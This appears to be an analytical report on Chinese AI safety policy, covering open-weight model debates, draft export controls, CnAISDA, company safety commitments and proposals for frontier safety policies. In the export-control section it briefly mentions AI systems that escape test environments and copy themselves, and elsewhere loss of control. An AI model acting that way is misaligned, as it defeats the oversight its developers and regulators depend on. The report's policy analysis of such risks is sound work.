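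Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio debated the risks of open models on a panel in Paris in February 2025, before an international AI summit. According to the BBC, Bengio warned that criminals could misuse open models. Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because people who can see how a system works are more likely to find and fix its problems. She also said that the secrecy of the big American companies made people nervous. Bengio conceded that faults were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

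Fu accepts that AI systems have problems serious enough to need finding, which is consistent with having signed the Beijing red lines a year earlier. But Fu does not answer the point about criminals. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the developer, who can publish a corrected version. A criminal can keep using the old version, and may learn from the researcher's report how to exploit the flaw. Openness makes people safer only if researchers find flaws before attackers do and users install the corrected versions.

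Concordia AI reported that Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan all spoke at its July 2026 forum in Shanghai, where open weights were again on the agenda. Open weights are a problem for ideas that Zhou and Xue are known for. Under Zhou's "AI-45° law", safety should keep up with capability, but safety training that any user can remove should count for little. Xue's agile governance relies on correcting mistakes, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are published.

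### Why Beijing has allowed it

The Chinese government could stop these releases if it wanted to. Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, infers that officials did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

They also had practical reasons to allow publication. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing a model's weights lets developers elsewhere improve it and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it. A product director at Zhipu said openness also helps win trust, since American customers "just don't accept your API", which would give them access to a model running on the company's servers.

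Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control over AI's risks, and has not decided how to balance them. Some newspapers took Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for "open source and openness" as an endorsement of open-weight models. Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, and notes that Xi's next point was about risk and control.

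### Tiered governance

Chinese legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理), which would regulate some models more strictly than others. At the court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
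- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or open only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help people work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and any whose published weights could help them find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

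Huang's test is whether a model is dangerous. Chen's test is broader, since a technology can matter to national security by being either dangerous in the wrong hands or too valuable to give away.

China's commerce ministry began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Officials had made no decision by July, but they had discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That suggests they were thinking about valuable property as well as dangerous capabilities. Later that month, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the reasoning behind tiers to the public.

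### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a cautious release before the government required one. It launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker than both at turning a flaw into a working attack, although its score on one test of this skill rose to 54.4%, from 24.4% for the previous version.

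Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity and began warning the projects.

The delay gave defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little time to repair so many flaws. Z.ai had made only 53 of its findings public when the model launched. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) notes that the licence also requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. The requirement may influence a reputable cloud provider, but a criminal will ignore it.

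### What the export controls cover

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the draft in detail, and its main provisions for AI are these:

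| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | Tools that write and disguise malicious code capable of attacking critical systems; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents for the most sensitive government and military uses |
| Licence | Core technology of leading models, including their weights; AI that finds vulnerabilities; some chip designs and technology for large computing clusters |
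| Automatic licence or similar | Open-sourcing technology that would otherwise need an ordinary licence |
| No control | Technology already in the public domain; foreign customers' use of a model through an API or app |

These rules were still a draft in late November. But since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain respects. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition, since the largest used about a fifth of that amount, but that four exceed 2 trillion parameters. The ranking condition is the vaguest, because it can refer to overall performance, number of users, training efficiency or even safety.

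### Safety, national security or commerce

The commerce ministry told journalists that the controls were for safety and national security. It said criminals or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. It also said it wanted to encourage open source. It did not mention protecting China's commercial lead in AI.

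The proposed ban on malicious-code tools fits the stated reasons well. Colville says in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ban covers systems that are good at escaping test environments and copying themselves, two of the abilities that worry the scientists.

The licensing rules for leading models are less suited to keeping dangerous models from criminals. A company would need an ordinary licence to install such a model on a foreign customer's servers, but could get an automatic one to publish the same weights for everyone. A model could also need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. These rules make more sense as a way to protect valuable technology and record what leaves the country. ChinaTalk likewise puts them among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, though it notes that Xi considers such protection part of national security.

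So far the rules have not stopped publication. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to state media cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have successfully registered and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing"). Concordia AI wrote in its 29 October brief that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Colville agrees that the priority seems to be monitoring, but warns that the ministries could later use automatic licences to delay or block a release.

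The automatic licence would not cover anything on the banned list. If officials decided that a general-purpose model was good enough at cyberattacks to be put on that list, its developer could not publish it. That gives companies a reason to weaken such abilities before release. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weakened them in recent models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship.

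### Webster's case against expecting a crackdown

Webster argued in August that Beijing was unlikely to end open releases in general. He considered four dangers that might change officials' minds:

- Dissidents could use open models to organise. He thinks officials are confident that identity checks and surveillance would catch them.
- Attackers could use the models against Chinese networks. China is already vulnerable to foreign governments, and other attackers would also need skill, computing power and a motive.
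- Terrorists could get help with a pathogen. Officials might respond by requiring developers to filter training data or train models to refuse, without banning publication.
- A model could behave in a way nobody expected. The leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to meet such dangers first and leave China time to react.

The October draft supports Webster's prediction, since it lets open-sourcing continue. His third point is weaker as an argument about safety, because users can remove a model's refusals. But he claims only that officials may find such measures sufficient. His fourth point depends on a gap that could shrink, and it works only for dangers that appear quickly. A fault that takes a year to emerge would already be in the Chinese models people had downloaded.

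Webster accepts that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that, judging by the Covid pandemic, China would probably withhold information about the incident. Other countries would then lose the openness Fu defended, just when they most needed information.

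Companies may also close their models for business reasons. Webster thinks this best explains why Alibaba, which sells cloud services, kept back the strongest version of an earlier Qwen series. Business reasons could also explain its decision in November.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The number of attacks carried out with open models does not measure how much harm the models add, because the attackers might have carried them out with other tools. A better test would give teams of equal skill an open model, a closed model with its safeguards, or no AI, and compare what they could do to a contained network. If the open model gave attackers little extra help, the case against releasing it would be much weaker.

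It would also help to know whether safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes designs that resist tampering and methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a model, but reports criticism that these reduce useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Independent teams could test the safeguards by trying to restore the offensive abilities that Tencent and Moonshot say they reduced. If restoring them took nearly as much money and skill as training a new model, publication would be far less risky.

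Fu's argument needs different evidence. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws outsiders find in open and closed models of similar ability, and how quickly users install the fixes. Z.ai keeps a public record of the flaws it has used GLM-5.3 to find in software projects, which should eventually show how many the projects fixed before anyone exploited them.

The answer may depend on the danger. A software company can repair a flaw soon after someone reports it, but there may be no quick defence against a new pathogen. Even if open models helped defenders more than hackers, Huang's proposal to withhold models that could help make biological weapons would still be sensible.

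## Do the scientists shape Chinese policy?

Some Chinese scientists who warn about AI also advise ministries and help write standards. Since February 2025, several of them have also represented China in talks with foreign safety institutes. One explanation for their prominence is that people such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are policy entrepreneurs, who promote an idea inside a political system until officials take it up. Another is that the state gives them a platform because foreigners trust them, but makes its rules for other reasons.

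Both explanations could be partly true, because a government can take advice from the same people it sends abroad. If the scientists influence policy, their ideas should appear in rules that Chinese companies have to follow. If they mainly represent the government, they should spend most of their time with foreigners, and the bodies they lead should have little to do in China. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, is a good test case because its members, its founding text and much of its history are public.

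### Rival bids in 2024

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues found no immediate sign that China would follow until June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea in reply to comments by Max Tegmark. The next month Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing international network, according to Elmgren and Guest in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*

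Several groups then tried to become that institute:

- Zeng Yi had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June.
- A Shanghai group launched in July with a name much like that of a safety institute.
- Zeng's Beijing institute followed in September. It shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", using the usual abbreviation for a national AI safety institute, and hosted its British counterpart in October.
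- A website with no named people or organisations appeared by September. It used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. Zeng showed nearly the same name on a slide at the United Nations that month.

Elmgren and Guest thought this rivalry was one reason for the delay. Another was that Beijing wanted to lead in AI governance and may not have liked copying a British and American model. It also risked embarrassment if it set up an institute and the Americans then kept it out of the network. China was not among the network's ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

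This history supports the view that the scientists are policy entrepreneurs. Yao and Zhang publicly called for an institute seven months before China had one. But the government also had a motive to create one, because foreign governments were starting to coordinate through a network that China could not easily join without an institute. The scientists may have persuaded officials or asked for something officials already wanted.

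### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. MIRI wrongly dates its founding to June 2025. The mistake may come from a study of CnAISDA that MIRI cites, which Singer and colleagues published that month.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight member bodies from CnAISDA's website:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
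- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor the Shanghai group that had competed with it is on the list, though Zeng is one of CnAISDA's experts. Singer and colleagues think that forming a network spared the government from having to choose one of the competing institutions. CCID's inclusion surprised them most, because it has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. CCID may provide administrative support, or represent people who put development first.

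Tsinghua is central to CnAISDA. The network's address and telephone number are there, and Xue's institute co-hosted the launch with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue introduced the network and Yao gave the main speech. Fu Ying, who also works at Tsinghua, announced the network at another Paris event and in a newspaper article. She wrote that it had government support, but did not say from which department.

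China had also sent a vice premier to Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, a first-hand account by an attendee of several side events, describes the government delegation as "quite low-key". The academics who launched CnAISDA were therefore among the more visible Chinese speakers, as one would expect if the state wanted scientists to speak for it.

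The English name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) puts safety first, but its Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo* (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while development remains the main concern at home. DigiChina points out that balancing development and security is one of Xi's core messages. But the founders could have put "safety" first in English simply because similar foreign bodies were called safety institutes, so the word order is weak evidence about what CnAISDA does.

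### The six-point initiative

At the launch CnAISDA presented an initiative on international cooperation. Its six points are:

1. The United Nations should be the main place for discussing governance, while safety institutes exchange good practice. Together they should be able to curb the spread and use of dangerous models.
2. Countries should work together against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
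3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, set up early warning for systems that may threaten humanity's survival, and invest more in safety research.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share information on safety standards, rules and technology.
5. Governments should support international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess global risks.
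6. Leading AI countries should help developing ones with infrastructure, testing platforms and training.

The third point is close to what Yao, Xue and Fu had signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but much less demanding. CnAISDA named no red lines, did not ask for compulsory registration of models, and set no deadlines for Chinese companies in any of its six points.

The two language versions also differ on the second point. In English, CnAISDA supports joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation". The Chinese text mentions only the production and spread of false information. The reference to manipulation may have been a concession to foreigners who accuse China of manipulating opinion abroad, or a translator may have added it for clarity.

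One would expect a weaker text from a body that needs government approval, but eight institutions with different interests would probably have produced one anyway. The initiative shows that a document with official support can express concern about existential risk, but not that the government accepted any of the scientists' specific demands.

### What CnAISDA lacked in 2025, and what it has done since

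Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA when they studied it in 2025. Its website was only in English. By comparison, the British institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, notably CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, but CnAISDA did not appear to have a testing role of its own.

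CnAISDA was more active by July 2025, when it organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reports that this was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed the government's support before. His statement makes it more likely that the commission was the sponsor, as Singer and colleagues had suspected, though he did not say so.

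In October 2025 the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and had taken little substantive action against risks of global scale. Because they also wrote the first study, this article does not independently confirm it.

CnAISDA organised another event on 18 July 2026, a closed-door evening discussion about frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University described it in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. More than 70 people took part, including science officials from foreign embassies and visitors from Britain, the United States and India.

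The discussion was more technical than the Paris initiative. Yao described his team's progress on automated testing of frontier models and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a way to grade the maturity of an organisation's safety work. But the speakers seem to have been presenting their own institutions' work. Participants also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutes, 17 months after China launched its own.

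The organisers said that CnAISDA would continue to strengthen cooperation with foreign institutes, "representing China". So far its record fits the second explanation better, because it brings Chinese experts together with foreigners and has no visible power over Chinese companies. It is still useful to the scientists, because officials who need them for foreign meetings have a reason to keep listening to them. But any influence the scientists have on rules has to come through other bodies.

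### The party's decisions

The July 2024 Third Plenum resolution is the most authoritative text the scientists can point to. It came four months after Yao, Xue and others presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing. The resolution called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected this to produce an institute that would test models in China. The scientists got CnAISDA instead, which is not tasked with testing models. If they influenced the resolution, they had much less influence over how officials carried it out.

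Chinese officials have included AI safety in emergency planning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan released on 25 February 2025 listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a study session on a "safer China", the Politburo placed AI safety under public security and called for prevention.

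In April 2025 the Politburo held a session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this suggested that CnAISDA's group might be influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with that, since CnAISDA had asked for early warning two months before the session.

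But the words have an older source. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. The second is "monitoring and early warning" and the third is "response and rescue". Officials already used these terms for floods and epidemics. In July 2023, months before the first safety institute existed, China's ambassador to the United Nations also called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" for AI. Someone drafting the Politburo summary could have written the same sentence without reading anything from CnAISDA.

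The identity of the briefer is better evidence that some scientist had influence. Zheng Nanning, who addressed the April session, is not one of the Tsinghua group, and Concordia AI reports that he had not spoken publicly about the safety or governance of frontier AI before that July. If he gave the leaders the same warning about self-improving systems that he gave later, they heard it from a scientist outside the campaign for an institute. He may have got the idea from Yao or Zeng, but nothing published shows that he did.

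Xi repeated the formula in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems." By then it was standard official language. He also mentioned loss of control in the same speech, which was newer and is slightly better evidence of scientific influence. But Chinese officials had used similar language for years, so he could have taken it from them.

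### The company commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to:

- set up dedicated safety teams;
- test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses;
- protect data;
- secure the software and hardware that their models run on;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
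- do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

The commitments resemble those that companies from several countries had made at the Seoul AI summit that May. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories put more weight on thresholds. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax later.

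There is good evidence that foreign practice influenced what followed. When CAICT asked the 17 companies to report by March 2025 on how they were keeping their promises, it referred to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged the signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk. This explicit reference is much stronger evidence than similar wording would be. It shows that ideas reached China from American companies, but not that Yao or Xue brought them, since CAICT's staff could read the policies themselves.

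The commitments also came from an industry alliance close to the state. A former vice minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). A Chinese company might sign because the industry ministry would like it to, even if no scientist had asked.

CnAISDA presented a revised set of promises in July 2025. The first five stayed the same. The sixth now included preventing risks in "frontier fields", but the drafters removed the references to agents and robots and did not define the frontier risks. The new seventh promise, to take part in global discussions of AI safety, suits CnAISDA's mainly international work.

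Sources disagree about who signed this version. AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". Concordia AI reports that a new website listed five companies (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both could be right if the website combined the signatories of the two versions. The newcomers are mainly known for phones, network equipment and computer security, so they added little coverage of the most capable models. If DeepSeek did stay out, one of China's best-known developers was able to ignore a government-backed text without any obvious penalty.

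DeepSeek's signature would not prove much either. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had published the safety framework they promised. Five of the other 17 signatories had not done so either, so the failure is not peculiar to Chinese companies. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. CAICT published short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to keep their commitments, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company was doing.

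The alliance has continued in the same way, with thirteen companies signing commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, shortly before OpenClaw became a national concern. CAICT's tests still depend largely on companies volunteering, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes an invitation to register for that year's first batch. These arrangements give scientists a place to try out their methods, but a company can still avoid a test it expects to fail.

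### Zhou Bowen at TC260

Zhou Bowen became chair of TC260's working group on AI safety in March 2026. This is stronger evidence of influence than any speech, because a chair can put subjects on the agenda and affect which drafts go forward. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could accept each other's test results.

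TC260 published its priorities for the year four days later. AI Safety in China lists six:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- the security of services that imitate human interaction;
- agent safety;
- AI guardrails;
- data security and the protection of personal information.

Biological weapons and self-improving AI are not on the list by name, though standards for agents and guardrails could partly cover them. Zhou had only just started, so the list may reflect the committee he inherited more than his ability to change it. Still, having a prominent scientist as chair did not immediately put frontier risks at the top.

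The second priority may have come from a laboratory's ideas, since it matches the maturity model that Xu Jia, from Zhou's laboratory, presented at CnAISDA's event in July. If TC260 adopts a similar model, the resemblance will be hard to explain as coincidence. But TC260 announced the priority three months before the presentation. The laboratory may have suggested it, or TC260 may have chosen it and asked the laboratory to work on it. Dated drafts would help to establish which happened.

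An earlier TC260 text shows why it is unwise to read too much into a draft. In February 2024 TC260 told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The national standard that followed lists 31 risks, which Zhang and colleagues group under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The drafters were aware of concerns about catastrophic risks, but the standard did not require companies to test for them.

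The legal scholars who want an AI law to cover extreme risks are having similar trouble, since the national legislature promised only more "legislative research" on AI for 2025. AI Safety in China found a comparable gap at a World Internet Conference meeting in late 2025, where experts discussed frontier risks but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. Both cases fit Geopolitechs' remark that academic debate has limited effect, but they don't rule out private advice, which leaves little record.

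### Limits on what scholars may say

Chinese scientists evidently have some freedom to raise alarm about AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference, a state-backed event that the premier attended, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Such warnings do not challenge the party, and they even support its position that the world needs to cooperate on AI and that the United States should not exclude China.

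The limits are more likely to apply when a scientist's conclusion conflicts with official policy. DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's member institutions are subject to state supervision. A professor can ask for more safety research without much danger, but campaigning against counting political content as a safety risk, or saying publicly that China should accept the American lead in return for a slowdown, would be much riskier. There is little published evidence of officials telling AI scientists what to say, but self-censorship would leave no record.

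Chinese scientific associations can sound much like the government. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the 16 associations that issued a joint initiative in April 2026 are affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology. They condemned exclusive "small circles" and hoped to build a "community with a shared future for humanity", one of Xi's slogans. Some weeks earlier, several Chinese groups had announced boycotts of a leading AI conference that barred certain Chinese scholars, citing an American sanctions list. Many scientists probably resented the ban without any prompting, so their agreement with the government does not by itself show that anyone ordered it.

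These limits make influence hard to measure. If scientists mostly recommend what officials might accept, they will appear successful even if they change very little. A better sign of influence would be a recommendation that officials first resisted and later adopted.

The state also does not always choose its best-known scientists to represent it internationally. When the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the two Chinese members were Song Haitao, who works on industrial AI, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Neither belongs to the group that built CnAISDA. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so this is only modest evidence against the idea that the state has chosen the Tsinghua group to represent it.

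### What would prove influence

When a scientist and an official use similar wording, one may have copied the other, both may have copied a third source, or both may have been describing the same problem. Xue led the writing of a July 2024 report that called AI safety a global public good. A year later, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good. Xue was asking countries to cooperate against danger, while Li was supporting help for poorer countries to build their own AI, so counting matching words would overstate Xue's influence.

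Changes between draft and final rules are better evidence of influence. Anyone can compare the CAC's draft rules on generative AI with the final 2023 text and see what changed, when, and who benefited. There would be similar evidence of the scientists' influence if a draft lacked a test for dangerous capabilities, Tsinghua asked for one in a dated comment, and the final rule included it.

A rule that hurt companies' business would be even stronger evidence of scientists' influence. Officials lose nothing by praising "human control", but delaying a popular model drives away its developer's customers and may slow the growth that the leadership wants. If the government accepted those losses to reduce a risk that scientists had stressed and most companies had not, the simplest explanation would be that the scientists had persuaded someone. Even then, officials might have been responding to an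 incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face. The best evidence would therefore be a proposal that scientists made before the incident and that officials adopted almost unchanged.

### A proposal that could serve as a test

One such proposal, by Zhang and five colleagues, is that China should require frontier safety policies. The six include researchers from Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities. In a frontier safety policy, a developer decides in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the company will restrict access to the model and protect it better against theft before doing anything else with it.

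They find that China already has much of the machinery in its pre-release assessments, incident guidelines and emergency plans. What it mostly lacks are measures to prevent a catastrophe while a model is still in development. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They fit their suggestions into the four phases of Chinese emergency management:

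| Phase | What developers and officials would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Tie safeguards to capability thresholds; share information about threats; set up direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests; have computing providers look for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault; restrict or suspend access to the model; report the incident |
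| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the safeguards; rehearse past incidents |

Frontier safety policies would mainly serve the first two phases. To make them compulsory, Zhang and colleagues would add two conditions to the registration that companies must complete before offering a generative model to the public. At present a company has to submit documents about its training data and its plans for monitoring, and the model has to pass checks for the 31 risks. Under the proposal:

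1. The documents would include a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards that the company would add at each.
2. The checks would include tests for catastrophic risks. Regulators could use the ones that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

The government could let companies choose their own thresholds or set the required safeguards itself. Letting companies choose is easier to introduce, but a company could pick thresholds it did not expect to reach for years. Government requirements are harder to evade, but officials might set the wrong levels and be slow to correct them.

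The authors recognise that their plan works best for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure. It also depends on good tests and on companies reporting the results honestly. They note that in February 2026 Anthropic, which published the first policy of this type in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They take this as a reason to write such promises into regulation.

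Another weakness of registration as a safeguard is that it does not apply until a company offers a model to the public. The most powerful of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released. A policy filed with one model could still help if it also committed the company to test the next one during training, which is why Zhang and colleagues want thresholds above the current model's abilities. The CAC would then need a way to check what happens inside the company before the next registration.

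Registration included neither condition when the paper appeared in June 2026. Adding them would give Chinese companies more work and could delay their best models. The proposal is public and dated, and TC260 usually publishes its drafts for comment. If officials took up the proposal, outsiders could compare it with the drafts and see whether the thresholds remained after companies objected.

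## Who should set the rules: Chinese, Western and multilateral approaches compared

Neither China's registration rules nor an American company's safety policy can stop a model from escaping human control in the other country, so many people in the debate accept that countries need some common rules. Governments disagree about who should write them. China wants all countries to write them together through the United Nations. The European Union has passed its own law, which applies to anyone who offers a model there. Britain and the United States rely mostly on arrangements with the few companies that build the best systems.

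### What China has proposed since 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Under its short list of principles, states should respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, keep terrorists from misusing the technology, and test and grade its risks. They should also give developing countries a larger voice and discuss creating an international AI body within the UN. China also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries.

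The request most relevant to frontier risk was that AI should always remain under human control. The Initiative contains no thresholds or references to extinction, and a government could endorse all of it without changing how it treats its most advanced laboratory.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, was more practical. Concordia AI counts 13 proposals, several of them about safety. Countries would:

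- assess risks and prepare emergency responses;
- share information about threats;
- build common testing platforms and recognise each other's safety tests;
- spend more on making AI systems transparent and interpretable;
- write safety guidelines for open-source developers.

If regulators recognised each other's safety tests, developers could avoid repeating the same work in every country, but regulators would have to agree on what a safe model is. CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests in its late 2025 report and, according to AI Safety in China, found that they use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign testers concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate more on compliance with domestic laws and values. A European regulator might therefore learn little about a model's biological weapons risks from a Chinese certificate.

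China also issued the plan under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify any ministry responsible for carrying it out.

Xi spoke at the conference in person in July 2026. According to the *Full text* (2026) of his speech, he asked countries to keep AI open, keep it controllable, protect cultural diversity and improve global governance. He discussed frontier risk mainly under the second request and in his closing call to prevent loss of control. In the passage on safety, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls.

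His specific promises were all about development. Over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system. He did not promise to test Chinese models in any new way or to share the results.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, still saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other subjects. She thinks they now give it more prominence because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and foreign customers want to know that China shares their concerns. Her explanation is plausible, but China's most detailed requests on safety are still in the 2025 plan, which has less political authority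 than Xi's speech.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 but gave few details and no timetable. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

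RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) ("Russia and China have created an organisation for cooperation in AI") lists all the signatories. Ten are African, four are from Central Asia and four are from Latin America. Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan also signed, but the United States, India, Japan and every member of the European Union are absent from the list. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

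By November the agreement had 38 signatories, all of which EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls founding members. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational at that time.

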